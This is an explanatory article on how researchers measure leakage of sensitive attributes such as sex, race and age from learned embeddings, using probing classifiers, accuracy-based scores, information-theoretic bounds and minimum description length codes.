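# Measuring attribute leakage from learned representations with probing classifiers and minimum description length

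## What does it mean for a representation to leak an attribute?

Attribute leakage is a privacy problem in machine learning. Many systems first turn a person's text, image or record into a list of numbers, and someone who has only those numbers can often work out a fact about the person that nobody meant to pass on, such as gender, race or age. Researchers measure this leakage by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the numbers. They then report how often the probe is right (its accuracy), or how many bits it takes to send someone the correct answers with the probe's help (the minimum description length).

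### Encoders and the vectors they produce

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers, or vector. This vector is the input's representation, also called an embedding. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes encoders for words, sentences, images and logs of user activity. All are meant to preserve some of the input's meaning, so that, for example, words with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

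In a neural network that detects disease, the encoder is everything before the last layer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose encoder reduces each X-ray to a vector of 1,024 numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a probability of disease. The numbers have no labels such as "heart size" or "sex", so a person can't interpret the vector by looking at it, but a second classifier trained on the same vectors may be able to predict attributes such as the patient's sex.

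People share vectors for practical reasons. A phone can run the encoder and send only the resulting vector to a server for classification. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter whose operator receives only vectors of the emails. Medical centres have begun to share embeddings instead of scans because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, embeddings take less storage and bandwidth, and a partner can train a small model on them with little compute.

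Organisations also accumulate vectors internally. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that summarises hospital notes. The notes stay under strict access rules, but such a system may cache, log or index vectors computed from them, and an analyst who isn't allowed to open a patient's file may still have access to the index. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) reports that companies in the recommendation business frequently share embeddings of users and items with outside providers, and that many people assume these vectors are private because humans can't interpret them.

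An encoder that nobody has modified to protect privacy can leak an attribute it was never trained to recognise. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) ran five existing encoders on brain scans that were not in any of the encoders' training data, then trained a classifier to predict the patient's recorded sex from the vectors. The most revealing encoder had not been trained to recognise sex, yet the classifier using its vectors reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on women and on men, so blind guessing scores 50%.

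Sex is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a fact about a person that the representation should not reveal. The input may state such a fact directly, as when an email mentions the writer's age, or reveal it through patterns the writer never thought about, such as word choice. Human readers can miss those patterns. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience tried to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, and a simple probe on a model's vectors did better. Removing everything a human would recognise as sensitive is therefore a weak safeguard.

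### What the attacker has

How much a vector reveals depends on who is looking and what other information they have. Coavoux and colleagues make this precise with a set-up that later work has often reused. Each example has three parts: a text *x*, a label *y* that the service predicts (such as whether a review is favourable), and private facts *z* about the author, such as gender and age group. The user's device computes the vector *r(x)* and sends it. An eavesdropper sees *r(x)* but never *x*, and tries to infer *z*.

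The experiment runs in three phases:

1. The researchers train the encoder and the main classifier to predict *y* from *x*, and measure how accurate the classifier is. They then freeze the encoder.
2. They run the frozen encoder over texts whose authors' gender and age they know. This gives them pairs of *r(x)* and *z*.
3. They train a new network on those pairs and test it on vectors that it has not met.

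The network in the last phase is the probe. Training updates the probe's weights but not the encoder's, so its success depends on what was already in the vectors and how good the probe is at finding it. Coavoux and colleagues used a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and they concede that a representation can't be called safe just because a single attacker fails.

A real attacker would also need labelled pairs, which are fairly easy to get. Anyone who can run the encoder can make them from any texts whose writers' gender is known, even if the encoder wasn't trained on those texts. Song and Raghunathan concentrate on attackers with only 10 to 50 labels for each value of the attribute, arguing that someone with plenty of labelled data is doing ordinary supervised learning. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states that an attacker who cannot run the encoder must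 instead find out the attribute for some of the people in the release and match each label to the right vector. In a plausible case described by He and colleagues, a hospital that takes part in the sharing knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube, trains a probe on its patients' vectors, and applies it to everyone else's.

This attack is called attribute inference, and it differs from membership inference and inversion. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a given record was in the model's training data, so only people in that data are at risk. The eavesdropper on a spam filter, by contrast, threatens users who may have sent their first email long after training ended. In an inversion attack, the attacker tries to rebuild the input itself. Song and Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding. Attribute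 inference needs to recover only one fact, so it can succeed even when the text or image can't be rebuilt.

An encoder's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Bajar and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could match two scans of the same patient taken at different times. In a dataset of 150 people, the attacker correctly matched 13.9% of scans encoded with SAM-Med3D and 92.1% of those encoded with AnatCL. But sex was easier to predict from SAM-Med3D's vectors, with a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 67.7% from AnatCL's.

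### Base rates and bits

Accuracy is evidence of a leak only when it exceeds the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the attribute's most common value. In the German reviews that Coavoux and colleagues used, one gender made up 75.2% of the reviewers in the test set, and their best attacker only matched that base rate. On blog posts, where they had balanced the genders, the attacker scored 63.9% against a base rate of 50.0%, which does show a leak even though the accuracy is lower.

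European privacy regulators draw a similar line between a guess about a population and an inference about a person. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an inference counts against a dataset's anonymity only if it relies on that dataset and general knowledge would not have been enough to make it. For example, guessing that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour does not count.

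An attacker may already know something that predicts the attribute better than its base rate does. In He and colleagues' example, hospitals share chest X-ray vectors so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Patients with pneumothorax are much more likely to have a chest tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without the vector. The paper calls this imputation and separates it from what the vector adds among patients with the same diagnosis. Whether imputation should count as leakage depends on what the recipient was entitled to learn.

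Accuracy also doesn't measure the probe's confidence. Cross-entropy loss does, because it scores the probabilities the probe outputs. If the probe assigns probability *p* to a person's true value, the loss for that person is −log₂ *p* bits, and the cross-entropy is the average over everyone. Suppose a probe assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the true gender of three people. The losses are 0.32, 1 and 3.32 bits, and the average is 1.55. A probe that assigned 0.5 every time would have a lower average loss, exactly 1 bit, because cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. Coavoux and colleagues trained their attacker to minimise this loss.

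Entropy is the lowest average loss that anyone can reach without seeing the vectors. The way to reach it is to state the population's own proportions for every person:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where *Z* is the attribute and the sum runs over its possible values. For two equally common genders the entropy is 1 bit. For the German reviews it is 0.752 × 0.41 + 0.248 × 2.01, or about 0.81 bits: a lopsided attribute leaves less to find out.

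Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the vector *R* reduces that uncertainty:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Here H(Z | R) is the average entropy that remains once the vector is known. For example, imagine that 75 of 100 reviewers are women and that an encoder outputs only a 1 or a 0. Of the 50 reviewers who get a 1, 45 are women, and of the 50 who get a 0, 30 are women. The entropy starts at 0.81 bits. It is 0.47 bits among the reviewers with a 1 and 0.97 among those with a 0, which averages to 0.72. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.09 bits. The best guess is still "woman" in both groups, so a probe's accuracy stays at the base rate of 75%. A result like the one on the German reviews is therefore compatible with a small leak.

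Coavoux and colleagues call mutual information the obvious measure of leakage but do not use it, because it is hard to compute when *R* varies continuously. A probe offers a partial substitute. No forecaster can do better on average than one who states the true probabilities, so a probe's expected loss on new people cannot fall below H(Z | R). In the example, a probe that outputs 0.9 for a 1 and 0.6 for a 0 reaches this minimum of 0.72 bits, and any other pair of outputs gives a higher expected loss. Subtracting the probe's loss from the entropy of Z therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error. The vector may carry more information about the attribute that this probe failed to find.

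### Defences

Most papers that report these scores do so to show that a defence works. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, compare the main approaches. Adversarial training trains a simulated attacker alongside the encoder and penalises the encoder whenever the attacker predicts the attribute well. Projection finds the directions in the vector space along which a linear classifier can predict the attribute, and removes the vectors' components along them. Added noise shifts every coordinate by a random amount. Stricter versions add enough noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output may depend on the input.

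### Leakage is not unfairness

People often want such defences for fairness as well as privacy, and the two goals are easy to confuse. Leakage is a property of the vector, whereas unfairness is a property of the decisions someone makes with it, as when a disease detector misses more sick women than sick men. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one that tracks the disease and another that tracks sex and is unrelated to the disease. A probe can predict sex perfectly from this vector, but a detector that gives the sex number a weight of zero ignores sex in its decisions.

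The features a classifier uses for its task can also encode an attribute that is irrelevant to that task. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, where classifying by colour and classifying by shape both need the same two numbers but combine them differently. For instance, colour might depend on their sum and shape on their difference. A probe for shape would then succeed completely on the colour classifier's features, even though shape is irrelevant to that classifier. The researchers conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a decision uses the attribute.

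In practice, leakage does tend to go with differences in error rates between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of disease classifiers on chest X-rays. They measured how well a retrained final layer could predict age, race or sex from each classifier's frozen vectors, and how much the classifier's error rates differed between groups. The reported correlations between these two measures ranged from 0.59, for sex in models that detect pneumothorax, to 0.82, for age in models that rule out disease. Such a correlation does not prove that the models used the attribute, but it makes a leaky representation a reasonable place to start looking for that use.

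A representation also cannot guarantee fairness by itself. *Demographic parity* requires a classifier to accept members of two groups at the same rate. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can ensure this for every classifier built on it and every possible population. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore measure fairness separately from leakage for each encoder. On a dataset of tweets, their fairness score compares how often the classifier recognises tweets in the positive class for two groups of authors.

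## How is a probe's accuracy turned into a privacy score?

The most common privacy score is a probe's accuracy on people or texts that were not in its training data. Published scores depend on how researchers obtained that accuracy and how they then processed it, so two scores of 68% can mean very different things.

### The protocol

Like Coavoux and colleagues, Maheshwari and colleagues freeze a trained encoder, compute vectors with it, and train a new probe on those vectors. One of their datasets has 200,000 tweets, each labeled for sentiment and for whether the text is in African American English or Standard American English. They treat the dialect label as the writer's race.

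The probe is a two-layer neural network, the standard `MLPClassifier` in the Python library scikit-learn. The researchers train it to predict race from the vectors of the dataset's original validation set, then run it on those of the test set. The leakage is the percentage of test predictions that are correct. They repeat this with five random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights, and average the results.

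The researchers used the validation tweets to choose the encoder's settings but did not train it on them, so vectors from these tweets should resemble those of future users more closely than vectors from the training set would.

When a dataset contains several records for each person, researchers have to split it by person rather than by record. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) studies face recognition systems, which store a vector for every enrolled person. An attacker who has a labelled vector for someone can match it to a new photo of the same face and copy the label. That attack would succeed against any vector that still identifies people, so the researchers test their attackers only on people who were not in the attackers' training data. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues keep all of a patient's hospital notes in the same split.

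Repeating the experiment shows how much a leakage score varies by chance. For an encoder with no defence, Maheshwari and colleagues report leakage of 86.56%, plus or minus 0.83 points over the five seeds. Their defence, which combines added noise with adversarial training, lowers leakage to 61.74% but increases the spread to 5.05 points, so a single run could have given a score well above or below the average.

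### Why the probe has to be new

Adversarial training already includes a classifier that tries to predict the attribute, but Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that its accuracy should not be reported in place of a probe's. They define an attribute as leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the vectors with better than chance accuracy.

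Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to recognise the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race. The tweets were balanced by race, so guessing would score 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, as if the encoder had removed race completely. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On a separate collection of 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

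The same thing happened with the other attributes tested. In each case below, the adversary's final accuracy was around 50%. The "mention" task is to tell whether a tweet addresses another user.

| Main task | Attribute | New attacker, no defence | New attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
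| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training did remove some information about race, but it barely changed the results for gender and age.

Overfitting was one possible explanation. The encoder and adversary might have removed race from the representations of the training tweets without learning to do so for other tweets. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained new attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Overfitting would have left these attackers near 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. The representations of the training tweets therefore still encoded race, and the adversary had stopped detecting it. Öztürk and colleagues suggest that this can happen when an encoder moves the attribute into directions that the current adversary no longer uses.

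Öztürk and colleagues saw a similar gap in one version of their defence. The classifier used in training predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, while an attacker trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. That version applied the training penalty to a randomly perturbed copy of the vector rather than the vector the system stores, which may explain part of the gap. They now report results only from attackers trained separately from the defence.

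### Accuracy and the base rate

The tweets in Maheshwari and colleagues' test set are balanced, so the base rate is 50% and a leakage of 86.56% is 36.56 points above it. Their results on Adult, a dataset of US census records, are harder to interpret because the sensitive attribute is sex and the paper does not give the proportions of men and women. An encoder protected by added noise has a leakage of 68.12% on this dataset. If about two thirds of the people are men, always guessing "man" would score almost as well as the probe.

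An obvious correction is to subtract the base rate, the share of examples with the most common attribute value, from the probe's accuracy. This can reverse a comparison between datasets. Suppose a probe scores 64% on a set of tweets with a base rate of 63%, and 56% on a set of biographies with a base rate of 54%. Accuracy is higher on the tweets, but it exceeds the base rate by 1 percentage point there and by 2 on the biographies.

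Subtraction has a weakness of its own, because a small excess doesn't always mean a small leak. Imagine a test set of 1,000 people, 670 of them men, and two probes that each classify 681 people correctly:

| | Always "man" | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men classified correctly, of 670 | 670 | 640 | 456 |
| Women classified correctly, of 330 | 0 | 41 | 225 |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
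| Points above the base rate | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
| F1, counting women as positive | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| F1, counting men as positive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Probe A predicts "man" nearly every time and has learned very little. Probe B has the same accuracy, but it correctly classifies about two thirds of the women and two thirds of the men, which is a serious leak. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups, distinguishes the two probes.

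A probe's accuracy can also fall below the base rate. When an attribute has two equally common values, as in Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, 45% accuracy is as informative as 55%, because an attacker can reverse every guess. Liu and colleagues therefore report the absolute distance from chance, which they call the LeakageGap. But their attribute has five values, so accuracies equally far above and below chance are not equally informative. A probe that was always wrong would rule out only one value per person, and an attacker choosing at random among the other four would be right 25% of the time.

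Balancing the attribute overall may not be enough if the attribute correlates with the encoder's main task. In one experiment, Elazar and Goldberg arranged the encoder's training data so that men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. On such data, a probe could predict gender with 80% accuracy from sentiment alone. To prevent this, they trained and tested the probe on data where gender and sentiment were unrelated.

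### Other ways to score the probe

Coavoux and colleagues turn accuracy into a score that rises with privacy. For attributes such as gender and age, their privacy measure is

privacy = 1 − X

where X is the attacker's average accuracy over the two attributes. Even a vector that reveals nothing can't score 1, because an attacker who always guesses the most common value is still right some of the time. On their US reviews, the highest privacy that guessing allows is 36.4%, and the undefended encoder scores 36.1%. On their blog posts, the limit is 49.8% and the encoder scores 40.8%. The blog encoder has the better score, but it falls 9 points short of its limit, whereas the review encoder falls only 0.3 short. Averaging can also hide a difference between the attributes. On the German reviews the attacker gained nothing over the base rate for gender but gained 7.7 points for age.

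For news articles, Coavoux and colleagues tried to predict which of five frequently mentioned people appear in the text. Any one name is missing from most articles, so an attacker who always answered "absent" would have a high accuracy. They use 1 − F instead, where F is an F-score. The usual version, F1, is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of names the attacker correctly reports as present, FP the number it wrongly reports as present, and FN the number it misses. Correct answers of "absent" do not count. On one news dataset, adversarial training raised the privacy score from 78.3% to 100%, meaning the attacker did not correctly report any names. An attacker that always answers "absent" also produces a score of 100%, even if it assigns a name a higher probability in the articles that contain it.

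F1 also depends on which value counts as positive. In the table above, always guessing "man" has a higher F1 than Probe B when men are the positive class, and an F1 of zero when women are. The F1 of a blind guess changes with the base rate too. Always answering "present" gives an F1 of 0.33 if the name appears in 20% of articles and 0.67 if it appears in half.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems by using the probe's scores without turning them into yes-or-no answers. He and colleagues define it as

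AUROC = Pr[s(R₊) > s(R₋)] + ½ Pr[s(R₊) = s(R₋)]

where s is the probe's score, R₊ is the vector of a random person who has the attribute, and R₋ is the vector of a random person who does not. AUROC is therefore the chance that the probe ranks such a pair correctly, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to the attribute has an expected AUROC of 0.5 however rare the attribute is. If the probe outputs only "yes" or "no", AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

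An overall AUROC of 0.5 can still hide a leak within subgroups. Suppose a probe tries to tell which of 13 patients have a chest tube, and gives them these scores:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 5 patients, score 2 | 1 patient, score 1 |
| No collapsed lung | 3 patients, score 4 | 4 patients, score 3 |

Pairing each patient who has a tube with each patient who doesn't gives 8 × 5 = 40 pairs. The probe ranks 20 of them wrongly, so its AUROC is 0.5. Each wrongly ranked pair consists of a patient who has both a tube and a collapsed lung and a patient who has neither. But anyone who knows each patient's diagnosis can use the same scores to identify every patient with a tube.

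### Taking the strongest of several attackers

All of these scores describe a particular probe, and a different probe might do better. Öztürk and colleagues deal with this by training four kinds of attacker and reporting the highest balanced accuracy on people the attackers have not seen:

- logistic regression, which can only separate the groups with a flat boundary;
- a neural network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units;
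- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar training vectors;
- a support vector classifier with a kernel that allows curved boundaries.

The result can depend on which probe is used as the attacker. LEACE is a defence that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute. It lowered the balanced accuracy of logistic regression on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network scored 95.8% before LEACE and 96.0% after. But a more powerful probe isn't always a better attacker. On one experimental encoder, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 64.3%, while logistic regression scored 50.8% and the neural network 50.0%.

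A probe's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. On one set of vectors that had bunched tightly around a single direction, a deep network put every photo in the majority class, which looks like perfect privacy. It had been trained without rescaling the inputs or giving the classes equal weight. Öztürk and colleagues take both steps for the two attackers that minimise a cross-entropy loss, the neural network and logistic regression.

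Taking the maximum biases the score slightly upward. If four attackers all predict gender at random, the highest of their accuracies will usually be a little above 50%. The paper therefore describes gender leakage as "near chance" up to 52.5%. Ethnicity has four values and a chance level of 25%, so the paper describes its leakage as near chance up to 27.5%.

Even the strongest of the four attackers is limited by its training data. The researchers trained the attackers on one collection of photos and tested them on others. When they instead trained attackers on half of the people in the ethnicity test set and tested them on the other half, leakage from one defended model rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. An attacker with data that resemble the target may therefore be much more dangerous than one would expect from the published score.

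A leakage score also needs a measure of usefulness, because a vector that is the same for everyone reveals nothing but can't be used to tell people apart. At its strictest setting, an earlier defence called PFRNet brought gender leakage close to chance, but it also made the faces almost impossible to tell apart. When the system was allowed to accept one in 1,000 pairs of strangers as a match, it recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine matches.

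### Auditing vectors from a language model

Liu and colleagues apply much of this protocol to the language model that summarises hospital notes. They test whether a probe can predict a patient's race, as recorded by the hospital, from vectors the model computes from the notes. In the full dataset, 71.65% of the records belong to White patients, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always predicting "White". They therefore draw equal numbers of examples from five groups, giving 20,000 to train the probes and 2,500 to test them, with no patient in both sets. Random guessing would then be 20% accurate on average.

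They examine two vectors that a hospital system might store. The final-token vector is the model's internal state at the last piece of text before it starts writing, and the mean-pooled vector is the average of its states over the whole prompt. Their defence applies adversarial training only to the final-token vector. They then train two new probes, a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network.

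On the final-token vector, the linear probe scored 20.3% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 21.9%) and the neural network scored 20.6% (19.1% to 22.2%). Both intervals include chance accuracy. On mean-pooled vectors from the same model, the linear probe scored between 31.6% and 32.3%, depending on which layers the vector came from, and the neural network scored between 27.0% and 32.6%. The researchers then aimed the defence directly at the mean-pooled vector, but the lowest validation accuracy they reached was 30.8%.

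The difference between the two vectors is far larger than the sampling error, so the finding that protecting one vector leaves another exposed is well supported. The evidence that the defence protected the final-token vector is weaker, because that vector leaked little even without the defence. In a comparison model trained without adversarial pressure, the linear probe scored 23.0% and the neural network 21.9%. The neural network's interval, 20.3% to 23.6%, overlaps heavily with its interval after the defence. The linear probe's score for the defended model also varied with the patients, from 22.3% on the validation set to 20.3% on the test set.

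The result also depended on when training stopped. The researchers chose the model from step 1,200, using a rule they had fixed before looking at the test set. By step 2,000, the two probes were back at 22.7% and 22.8%.

### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy can also give a lower bound on mutual information, the number of bits that the vector reveals about the attribute. The bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For an attribute with two values and a probe with error rate *e*, it is

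I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − h(e)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If every guess a probe makes is given the same confidence, equal to the probe's accuracy 1 − e, then a correct guess has a cross-entropy loss of −log₂(1 − e) bits and a wrong one has a loss of −log₂ e bits. A fraction 1 − e of the guesses are correct, so the average loss is h(e). A probe's expected loss is never below H(Z | R), so H(Z | R) is at most h(e). The mutual information I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) is therefore at least H(Z) − h(e).

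When the two values are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit and the bound is 1 − h(e). Maheshwari and colleagues' results on tweets convert as follows:

| Encoder | Accuracy | Error rate *e* | h(e) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.56% | 0.134 | 0.57 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Noise and adversarial training | 61.74% | 0.383 | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits |

The undefended encoder leaks about three times as much as the defended one when leakage is measured in percentage points above the base rate, but its lower bound in bits is more than ten times as high. When accuracy is close to 50%, the bound grows roughly with the square of the excess over 50%. An accuracy of 55% gives a bound of 0.007 bits, and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.029. The bound is also sensitive to the spread between seeds. Lowering the defended encoder's accuracy by 5.05 points changes its bound to 0.01 bits, and raising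 it by the same amount changes the bound to 0.08 bits.

For an unbalanced attribute, the formula must use the attribute's actual entropy, H(Z). In the example with 670 men and 330 women, H(Z) is 0.915 bits and h(0.319) is 0.903, so an accuracy of 68.1% guarantees only about 0.01 bits of leakage. Using 1 − h(e), which assumes a balanced attribute, would incorrectly give 0.10 bits.

That example also shows that the bound can be well below the actual leakage. Probes A and B have the same accuracy and therefore the same bound of 0.01 bits, but Probe B's guesses alone carry about 0.09 bits about a person's sex. Accuracy doesn't include how the errors are split between the groups or how confident the probe was in each guess. If the probe's probabilities are available and reasonably accurate, the bound based on its actual cross-entropy loss is usually better.

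With *K* possible values, an attacker who turns out to be wrong still has K − 1 values to choose from, and the bound becomes

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

For Liu and colleagues' five equally common groups, H(Z) is 2.32 bits. An accuracy of 32% on the mean-pooled vector implies that the vector contains at least about 0.06 bits of information about the group. For the final-token vector, where accuracy is 20.3%, this lower bound is practically zero.

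## How does description length measure the effort a probe needs?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Minimum description length (MDL) reflects this difference, while accuracy does not. MDL is the smallest number of bits needed to send the attribute labels to someone who already has the vectors. This total includes the bits needed to convey the probe used to shorten the message.

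### Alice, Bob and the labels

The measure comes from an imaginary transmission. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe it for image labels, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, adapt it to probes. Alice has *n* people's vectors, r₁ to rₙ, and their attribute labels, z₁ to zₙ. Bob has the same vectors in the same order, but no labels. Alice wants to send him all the labels, without errors, in as few bits as possible. Researchers calculate how long the message would be without actually sending it.

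Alice could ignore the vectors. If the attribute has *K* possible values, she can spend log₂ K bits on each label, for a total of

L_uniform = n log₂ K

This is the uniform code. It takes 10,000 bits for 10,000 people and an attribute with two values. It would take about 46,400 bits for the 20,000 examples from five racial groups that Liu and colleagues used to train their probes.

Alice can send fewer bits on average if some labels are more likely than others. Suppose there are four age groups with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The uniform code uses 2 bits for each person. If Alice uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, she sends 1, 2, 3 or 3 bits, which averages 1.75. Bob can tell where each codeword ends because none of them is the beginning of another. The length of each codeword is −log₂ of the label's probability, and no other choice of lengths gives a lower average when the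 probabilities are right.

A probe supplies probabilities like these, and it supplies a different set for each vector. If Alice and Bob both have a probe *p*, she can send all the labels in

L_p = −Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | rᵢ)

bits, where the sum runs over the *n* people. This is the Shannon code. Papers on MDL usually write it as −Σ log₂ p(y | x), with *x* for the vector and *y* for the label. Many of the terms are fractions of a bit, but Alice can encode the whole sequence as one message, so rounding adds at most one bit in total.

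The formula is the probe's cross-entropy loss, summed over people instead of averaged. In the earlier example of three people, the labels would take 4.64 bits with the probe and only 3 with the uniform code, so Alice would do better without that probe. Ordinary training already minimises cross-entropy, so anyone who trains a probe is also searching for a short code. Only the units need converting, since most software computes the loss with natural logarithms, and dividing the result by 0.693 gives bits.

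A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | R). Compared with a code that uses only the population's label proportions, Alice therefore saves on average at most I(Z; R) bits per label, the mutual information between the labels and the vectors.

### Why Alice has to pay for the probe

The Shannon code assumes that Bob has the probe, but he can't train it, because he has no labels. Leaving out the bits needed to send it to him leads to absurd results. Suppose the 10,000 labels are coin tosses. A large enough network can memorise them all and assign each a probability close to 1, so its cross-entropy on these labels is almost zero. Alice would then seem able to send 10,000 coin tosses in almost no bits.

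Blier and Ollivier prove that if the labels are random and all values are equally likely, the chance that any program, counting its own length, encodes them in over 11 bits fewer than the uniform code is less than one in 1,000. A probe that has memorised such labels is therefore unlikely to shorten the message much, because its weights contain the labels and must be sent too.

The most direct solution is to send the weights first and the labels second:

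L_two-part = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | rᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the probe's weights, and L(θ) is the number of bits Alice needs to describe them. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces this two-part code to a 1978 paper by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, which also introduced the term "minimum description length". Rissanen's principle was that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. A complicated model therefore has to improve the predictions enough to offset the extra bits needed to describe it.

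For neural networks, the two-part code is far too long if Alice sends each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. A probe with 64 hidden units, two outputs and a vector of 1,024 numbers as input has 65,730 weights, which would take 2.1 million bits. The uniform code sends 10,000 binary labels in 10,000 bits, less than 1% of that. Any vector would look useless by this measure, however much it leaked. Researchers therefore use the variational code and the online code, which account for the probe in fewer bits.

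### The variational code

Most weights don't need 32 bits, because a rough value would predict the labels just as well. In the variational code, Alice describes each weight only as precisely as the predictions require.

Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob agree on a probability distribution α over the weights, called the prior. It might say that every weight is probably close to zero. Alice then uses the labels to choose a second distribution, β. It is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for weights that don't. The codelength is

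L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | rᵢ) ]

The first term is the cost of the weights. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far β is from α:

KL(β ‖ α) = E_β [ log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) ]

Its two parts correspond to the bits Alice sends and the bits Bob recovers. Alice draws a set of weights θ at random from β and sends it with a code based on α, which takes −log₂ α(θ) bits. The draw requires random bits, which she can take from another message that she also wants Bob to have. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can work out β himself and recover those −log₂ β(θ) bits, so Alice subtracts them from the total. This is usually called the bits-back argument.

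To see how the cost behaves, take a single weight and suppose α is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| What the probe needs from the weight | β for this weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: any typical value will do | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 bits |
| A value of about 1, give or take 0.1 | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 3.33 bits |
| A value of about 1, give or take 0.01 | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.01 | 6.64 bits |

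A weight that the probe doesn't use adds nothing to the description length, and each extra decimal place in a weight adds about 3.3 bits. A large probe can therefore have a short description if only a few of its weights matter.

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, calculated with the same sum as in the Shannon code but averaged over weights drawn from β. Making β wider reduces the first term but usually increases the second, because less precise weights give worse predictions. The researcher trains the probe to minimise the sum of the two terms, so the final loss is the codelength. Voita and Titov use a version of this method that also removes neurons the probe doesn't need, so they can inspect the size of the remaining network.

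Blier and Ollivier tested whether the variational code handles memorisation correctly. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Ordinary training can make this network memorise random labels. But under the variational code, the codelength for random labels settled at that of the uniform code, and the number of bits used for the weights fell to zero. Memorising a label took at least as many bits as it saved, so training left the weights at the prior. With true labels, the code was much shorter than the uniform one, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

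### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe at all. Bob trains an identical copy from the labels he has already received. The two of them agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and a random seed, so that training on the same data gives them the same weights. They also divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. Then:

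1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, because neither of them has a trained probe yet.
2. Both train a probe on those t₁ labels and their vectors.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂, and Bob uses the same probabilities to decode them.
4. Both train a new probe on all t₂ labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They continue until Bob has every label.

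The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(zⱼ | rⱼ)

where *i* runs from 1 to S − 1, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and *j* runs over the labels in the block that follows, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

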